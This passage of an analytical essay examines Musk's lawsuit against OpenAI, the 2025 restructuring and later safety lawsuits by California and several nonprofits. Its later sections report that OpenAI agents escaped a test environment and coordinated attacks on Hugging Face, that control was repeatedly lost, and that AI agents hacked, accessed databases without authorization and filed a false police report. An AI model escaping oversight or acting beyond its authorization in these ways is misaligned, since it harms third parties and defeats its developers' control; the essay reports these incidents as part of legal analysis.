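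Toner and McCauley's testimony about Altman's honesty bears on safety as well as character, because a board can oversee a dangerous technology only if the chief executive tells it the truth. They had been responsible for that oversight, so their testimony deserves more weight than a general complaint that Altman is slippery. It also calls for some caution, because they had been on the losing side of a bitter dispute with him.

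The text messages shown at trial may be the most important disclosure for safety, though they drew less attention than others. WIRED reported that after the board fired Altman in November 2023, he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, chose new board members, and Altman then presented the names to the old directors as a condition of his return. Musk had alleged something similar in his first complaint, and the messages gave the public evidence for it. If a chief executive can choose the people who are supposed to restrain him, nonprofit control is a weaker safeguard than it appears. The board has since added other directors, so the messages don't prove that it still defers to him.

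Musk's lawyers also brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a financial stake, such as the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion (Axios). These dealings raise questions about conflicts of interest rather than safety. Republican lawmakers were investigating Altman's investments during the trial, but Semafor linked their inquiry to Wall Street Journal reporting, so Musk's lawsuit deserves little credit for it.

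According to notes of a call in September 2017, Musk wanted to know how OpenAI could move from a nonprofit to some kind of company, and said it "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". WIRED reported that OpenAI's founders also described this moral reputation as an advantage in emails and testimony. It helped them recruit researchers and win goodwill from politicians and the public.

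The remark helps critics argue that OpenAI owes the public something. If researchers joined OpenAI and officials trusted it because it was a charity, then its nonprofit status was worth a lot to the business that grew out of it. The remark does not show that the founders were insincere, since people can believe in a mission and also notice that it helps with hiring. In the same call, Sutskever suggested that the mission should be to minimize existential risk by building "friendly AGI".

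### The plan that OpenAI changed

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation would run its business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and support work in areas such as health care, education and science. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer, opposed the plan in submissions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, he pointed out that the announcement did not mention AI safety among the nonprofit's future activities.

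On 5 May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It completed the restructuring on 28 October, once both attorneys general had agreed not to object. The table compares the old structure, the abandoned plan and the final structure.

| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board manages it | The corporation runs it without the nonprofit | The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them |
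| Mission and profit | The mission comes first | No rule puts the mission first | Only the mission counts on safety and security; directors weigh it against other interests elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | A capped stake, plus any profit left after investors and employees reach their caps | Roughly 10% to 20% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |

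The 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the fullest list of conditions. Several concern safety or the state's ability to monitor it:

- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
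- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can stop the release of a model even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, may not sit on the corporation's board. He may attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.
- Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the corporation must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission.
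- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's mission or in who controls it.

The rule about ignoring shareholders improved on what OpenAI had offered in May. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Bonta that month, described only the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. The Delaware Department of Justice listed the same rule among the commitments Attorney General Kathy Jennings had secured.

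How much these powers achieve depends on the people who hold them. When Whitmer spoke in November 2025, the committee had four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff, and he doubted they would block a product worth billions of dollars. Three of the four also sat on the corporation's board. Bonta's agreement offers a modest remedy, requiring directors in that position to take annual training on their separate duties. Under another clause, OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, but the clause doesn't name any.

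Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The closest thing to a counterexample is Altman's dismissal in 2023, which lasted a few days.

The public also lost the old structure's caps on investors' profits and its plan for AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were supposed to end once OpenAI achieved AGI, which the nonprofit would then govern for everyone's benefit. Now the corporation can sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft has rights to it until 2032. Whitmer considered the result much better than the December plan but "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

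### Why OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control

OpenAI (2025) did not mention Musk when it announced the change, and said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The omission is weak evidence that Musk made no difference, because OpenAI was fighting him in court and had reason not to credit him. Jennings also attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. Elected officials like to take credit, but her account agrees with OpenAI's, and she and Bonta could have gone to court to block the plan.

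Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after Musk had filed his federal lawsuit but before he asked for an injunction. Her office said she was reacting to news of OpenAI's plans. Bonta told Fortune (2025) in October 2025 that his investigation had taken a year and a half. That would put its start in the spring of 2024, soon after Musk's first lawsuit and Public Citizen's letters, any of which might have influenced him.

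California Attorney General Rob Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. He wrote that Musk had not shown that joining would benefit the public, and that Musk seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes (*California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Bonta continued his own investigation.

Musk's best claim to some of the credit is the March 2025 ruling, which offered an early trial. From then on, OpenAI had to worry about a jury as well as two attorneys general. It was also under pressure from investors. Its lawyers told Bonta that recent funding depended on changing its structure soon, so a long legal fight could have put that money at risk.

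The ruling may have put pressure on the attorneys general too. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, said in *Emergency pod* that the judge could appoint someone else to represent the public's interest if she thought an attorney general was failing to act for political reasons. On 1 May Gonzalez Rogers let the charitable trust claim continue, and four days later OpenAI announced its new plan. The timing suggests a connection, but OpenAI probably needed more than four days to negotiate with two states and redesign the company.

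Nonprofits and former employees were campaigning at the same time. On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month, Lessig, Hinton and others signed an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), asking both attorneys general to oppose the plan. Whitmer believes such advocacy gave the attorneys general the courage to challenge a rich opponent. He took part in the campaign, so he is not a neutral judge of its success.

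The terms of the October deal support him, however. His group worried mainly that profit would overwhelm the mission, and the deal addressed that worry on safety. The attorneys general clearly did not take their terms from Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff, who dismissed the deal as an attempt to "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

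Musk's involvement also gave OpenAI a way to answer its other critics. In their letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofits' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". They accused the petitioners of wrongly claiming that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, though that had been the plan when the petition was written. To show that the 2019 structure had been a good one, they quoted the former employees' rejected brief, which called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard", and in the same sentence described the brief as supporting Musk. Bonta still demanded concessions, so the attempt to tie the critics to Musk seems to have had little effect on him.

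Musk's bid for OpenAI's assets may also have helped the nonprofit get a larger stake. But Jennings hired her own investment bank, Moelis, to examine the deal, and might have insisted on a better price anyway.

The attorneys general were probably the main cause of the change, because only they had both the authority to challenge the whole plan and a record of negotiating its terms. The coalitions supplied arguments that did not come from a competitor. Musk's lawsuit added pressure at an important moment, but Jennings and Bonta were already investigating the plan and could have stopped it without the lawsuit.

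Musk's most useful evidence came too late to affect the deal. OpenAI and the attorneys general had agreed on terms three months before the January 2026 dispute over Brockman's notes, and the witnesses testified even later. The evidence could still matter, because Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no important facts. If the trial exposed something OpenAI should have told him, he could argue that the condition had not been met. The messages about choosing the new board are an obvious candidate, unless he had already seen them.

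### What the feud took away

Critics of Musk gained from the lawsuit too. The 2017 call notes, for instance, hurt him as well, because his lawyers had quoted his wish for a "philanthropic endeavor" but left out his question about turning the nonprofit into a company. Cai and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that both men's credibility came under repeated attack. Halfway through the trial, Bloomberg's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) observed that each side seemed to be giving up the "moral high ground" that had once set OpenAI apart.

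Much of the attention went to the personalities. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that text messages between Altman and a former OpenAI executive became memes and the subject of parody songs. This attention makes it easy to treat the dispute as a choice between two unpleasant billionaires and forget the committee that can stop the release of a dangerous model.

Still, the feud made it easier, even for people who had followed only the gossip, to understand the safety argument that neither Musk nor Altman should have so much power. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the trial showed how much the future of AI depends on a few powerful people "and their personal rivalries". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former employees behind the rejected brief, told WIRED that Musk and Altman were right to fear what the other would do with superintelligence, and that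 "the rest of us should fear them both".

The late filing put a more lasting limit on what critics could gain, because the jury never decided what the notes and testimony proved. Nobody can withdraw that evidence, but OpenAI can still say that Brockman was refusing to make a false promise, and Musk can still say that Brockman was planning to betray him. A finding that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust would have given critics much stronger support than a damaging quotation. A finding that it had not would also have helped them, by showing which accusations to drop.

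## Safety claims brought by attorneys general and nonprofits

By late 2026, several states and a group of nonprofits had also sued OpenAI, accusing it, as Musk had, of breaking its promises about safety. None of them sells AI, so any problem they share with Musk must come from something other than rivalry.

### Why California refused to join Musk

An attorney general does not have to argue about standing in a case over charitable assets, because protecting those assets is part of the job. California has this authority over OpenAI because the company is based there, and Delaware because the nonprofit is incorporated there. Donors are in a much weaker position. Brian Quinn, who teaches corporate law at Boston College, told Fortune in 2024 that when donors sue to get their money back or redirect it, "All those cases fail." Quinn's claim was too sweeping, since Gonzalez Rogers later let Musk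 sue as a donor, though Musk lost.

Musk therefore had much to gain from relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, rejected his and Shivon Zilis's request for it on 14 April 2025. According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), she wrote that the request did not serve the overall public interest of Californians. The state also thought Musk, who had tried to buy OpenAI's charitable assets two months earlier, wanted them for his own purposes.

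Musk's lawyer answered that the state had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its nonprofit structure. This is only a partial answer, because although bidding for something already for sale is different from trying to force a sale, Musk still wanted xAI and its investors to be the buyers.

The lawyer also pointed out that labor groups, charities and former OpenAI employees had joined Musk in opposing the restructuring, according to *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI and the press treated independent critics as Musk's supporters, and so did his own side when it needed allies.

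OpenAI sent Noble's refusal to Gonzalez Rogers the next day, in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025) reported that Musk's lawyers told the judge the decision was not final and that they might ask a state court to review it. They said the refusal prevented "due representation of the People's interest". In June Noble wrote back that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and that she was replying only as a courtesy. OpenAI filed that letter in court too, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

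A plaintiff without an AI company would probably not have given OpenAI such a useful document. But the document did Musk little harm in court. Two weeks after Noble's first letter, Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's charitable trust claim continue.

Attorney General Rob Bonta refused to work with Musk but kept investigating OpenAI. Another competitor, Meta, had sent him a letter in December 2024 urging him to stop the conversion and warning of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if startups could enjoy a nonprofit's tax status until they began to make money, The Markup (2025) reported. Meta had a commercial interest, but Bonta could check its argument himself and ignore anything that only served Meta. Musk had more control than Meta because, as a plaintiff, he chose which claims to bring and which remedies to seek.

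OpenAI, like Musk, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to act against its opponent. In April 2026, three weeks before the trial, its strategy chief Jason Kwon asked them to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026)).

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

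On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its company in San Francisco Superior Court. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Around 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and some 700 of them then attacked, taking about 17,600 hostile actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

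Bonta relied on two California laws. The unfair competition law, which OpenAI had used in its counterclaims against Musk, forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The other law lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something everyone has a right to, such as clean water or a safe road. Neither law is about charities, so Bonta could sue over safety without the state's power over charitable assets, which Musk had wanted to use.

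To win on deception, California Attorney General Bonta has to show that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, but ignored or missed signs for weeks before the attack that agents had got out. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

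The nuisance claim requires more evidence of danger, because Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing poses a risk to the public serious enough to be unreasonable. His most striking evidence is OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was, and Bonta complains that OpenAI will not give him the details.

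Bonta does not have to prove that AI could wipe out humanity. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. This makes the case look like an ordinary lawsuit against a careless company, which should be easier for a judge to accept. It is still much closer to a case about AI safety than Musk's was, because Bonta needs evidence about OpenAI's models or their safeguards to win.

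OpenAI does not deny the attack, which it announced on 21 July as an "unprecedented cyber incident". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The dispute will therefore be about what OpenAI knew beforehand and whether its precautions were reasonable. Calling the incident "unprecedented" is a weak defense on the first point, because a company can warn about a kind of event before it first happens. According to Bonta, OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

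Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the nuisance and give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting every hostile action against Hugging Face would bring the total to $88 million. Even that is small for a company worth hundreds of billions, so the order to change its practices would matter far more.

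### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the same court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. The others were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) described them as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Tyler Whitmer, who had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

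The nonprofits also rely on the unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
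- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Hacking is the easiest of these to connect to existing law, although computer crime laws usually require intent, and the companies will say they didn't intend it. Developing AGI is much harder to connect to existing law. The nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that building it is dangerous enough to count as a nuisance or an unfair practice.

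Nonprofits are now suing Musk's company and using his warnings as evidence against it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes him comparing AI development to "summoning the demon". It also quotes Altman's 2015 remark about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, which Musk had used in his first complaint against OpenAI. Public Citizen cited Musk's complaint in 2024 when it asked Bonta to investigate. The group has now sued both Musk's company and Altman's, which makes it hard to believe that it was ever working for Musk.

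Quoting the executives partly solves the messenger problem, because courts generally allow a defendant's own statements as evidence and the companies can hardly dismiss their own leaders as jealous competitors. But a prediction about future AI is weak evidence of whether today's models are dangerous. One of the Altman quotations, in which AI probably ends the world but there will be "great companies" in the meantime, also sounds like a joke. Anthropic made a more formal admission when it told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This also deserves some caution, because companies list remote risks in investor documents to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

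Actual incidents are better evidence. The nonprofits cite two in which OpenAI's systems tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and accessed an Australian government health database without authorization. They cite two more in which Anthropic's systems made a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around vote data in Georgia. None of these was a catastrophe. To justify a freeze on all five companies, the nonprofits would need evidence about each one, and probably experts to explain how such incidents could lead to something much worse.

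Gonzalez Rogers, who kept that kind of testimony from Musk's jury, said a federal court might one day hold a trial on the risks of AI. The nonprofits are asking a state court to hold such a trial.

### How the plaintiffs compare

| | Musk | California | The nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial stake | Owned a competitor, xAI | None | None known |
| Standing | As a donor, for some claims only | Comes with the office | Must show they lost money or property |
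| Must danger be proved? | No | Yes for nuisance; for deception, only that OpenAI misled people about safeguards | Yes, to justify a freeze |
| Likely attack on motive | He wants to hurt a competitor | Bonta is a politician and has singled out one company | Hidden donors, or hostility to AI |
| What a loss would mean | His claims end, and OpenAI's conduct remains undecided | Possibly a ruling that OpenAI's testing was lawful | On standing, nothing about danger; on the merits, possibly a ruling that they had not proved it |

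Defendants can also attack the motives of plaintiffs who are not commercial rivals. When nonprofits with no AI business petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta in 2025, OpenAI told him that they were echoing its competitors. This kind of attack was much more believable against Musk, because OpenAI could support it with his emails, his bid for OpenAI and his own AI company.

The nonprofits sued five leading companies at once, which made it harder to accuse the nonprofits of helping one company against another. A freeze would still help developers outside the lawsuit, including Chinese ones, and the defendants may well say so. That argument would appeal to President Trump, who favors rapid AI development to keep the United States ahead of China.

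California has the opposite problem. An order against OpenAI alone could help Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, as a win for Musk would have done, although Bonta owns no AI company. Suing one company in a competitive industry can help its competitors, whoever brings the suit. Pusateri's complaint is fair if other labs have had similar incidents and the state ignores them, but it is not a defense of how OpenAI ran its tests. The state can enforce the law against one company without pursuing every other violator.

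The newer plaintiffs also have more to lose than Musk did. Nobody asked the jury in his case whether AI is dangerous, so his defeat had no bearing on that question. If a judge heard months of evidence about catastrophic risk and then ruled for the companies, newspapers could accurately report that the nonprofits had failed to prove their case. Readers might wrongly take this as proof that AI is safe, even though the nonprofits could fail to meet a legal standard while the risk was still too high. That mistake would be much more understandable than drawing the same conclusion from a ruling about when Musk filed his suit. An appeals court could do lasting damage by holding that only legislators can decide the pace of AI development, because trial judges in California would have to follow that ruling.

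### Has anyone used Musk's defeat against them?

The companies do not yet appear to have used Musk's defeat to discredit the November lawsuits. Pusateri did not mention it in his statement about California's case, and neither did Boone, Headwaters Wire, or Bot Mutiny in its report on the nonprofits. This evidence comes only from the first days of coverage. No defendant had responded to the nonprofits' complaint in court by 13 November, and lawyers may compare the lawsuits to Musk's later.

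Musk's case would be a poor comparison for Bonta's. Musk lost in May because he had sued too late, in 2024, over a change under way since 2019. Bonta sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, under a law that allows four years. The comparison would also be awkward for the companies the nonprofits are suing, because Musk runs one of OpenAI's co-defendants.

### Objections to relying on attorneys general

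Attorneys general have their own interests, since most states elect them and suing an unpopular company attracts attention. Bonta filed his case thirteen days after California's election for attorney general, so he was not seeking votes in that race, though he could have had later elections in mind.

The cases look less partisan now that officials from both parties are bringing them. Bonta is a Democrat. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier is a Republican who sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 under his state's consumer protection law. In September he asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. At least eight states have also sued over ChatGPT, alleging that it harms children and gives dangerous advice.

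Florida's September filing may already have had some effect. According to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training of its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Bonta says the pause lasted less than a week, from 25 September to 1 October. OpenAI may have paused for other reasons, but Musk's lawsuit did not lead to any pause.

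A more serious objection is that attorneys general often settle. Bonta and Kathy Jennings of Delaware settled over the restructuring in 2025, accepting safety commitments that fell short of what some nonprofits wanted. OpenAI is already offering to work with Bonta on "strong, practical safety standards". A settlement could bring better monitoring years before a trial would, and enforceable terms might benefit the public more than a verdict. But a settlement might also keep OpenAI's documents secret and its executives from testifying, which Musk's hostility got them to do.

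Nobody can force an attorney general to sue, either. Musk's lawyers were right that a refusal can leave the public without anyone to represent it, but the argument was weak in his case because Bonta was already investigating.

Even a state can struggle to get information from OpenAI. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and says the company "failed to substantially comply". According to his complaint, it sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may dispute this, but if he is right, a nonprofit with a much smaller budget would probably find it even harder to get information.

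### Objections to relying on nonprofits

The nonprofits may lose for lack of standing before a court considers whether AI is dangerous. Since 2004, a private plaintiff suing under California's unfair competition law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that an organization can qualify if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit itself. Heat Initiative, for example, might show that it took staff off other work to deal with harm caused by AI. The companies will probably reply that campaigning is such groups' ordinary work. The nuisance argument carries a similar risk, because private plaintiffs normally must show that the public nuisance caused them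 a special injury of their own.

If the case ended there, the nonprofits would have lost on a procedural question, as Musk did, even though they were not competitors. California does not face this problem, so a safety claim is less likely to fail on standing if a state brings it.

Money is another difficulty. Four nonprofits are suing five companies that can afford almost any number of lawyers, and the order they want is so drastic that the companies will spend heavily to prevent it. The case for a narrower order, such as one requiring outside monitoring of tests, would cost less to prove, and a judge could grant the order more easily, but it would not stop the development that the nonprofits consider intolerable.

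The companies will probably ask who is paying for the lawsuit, as OpenAI asked Encode. They have a stronger legal basis for asking this time because the nonprofits are parties to the case. But donors have some constitutional protection. In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the attorney general. The companies would also find it difficult to blame a competitor for funding the case, since several of the most likely ones are defendants.

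Lawsuits by people who don't compete with AI companies can even work against safety. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law when they announced that they would slow down together. If the users win, companies that want to be more careful may be afraid to coordinate, and each would then face the competitive pressure that Stuart Russell described to Musk's jury. A court order or law requiring them all to slow down would largely avoid this problem, because they would not need a private agreement.
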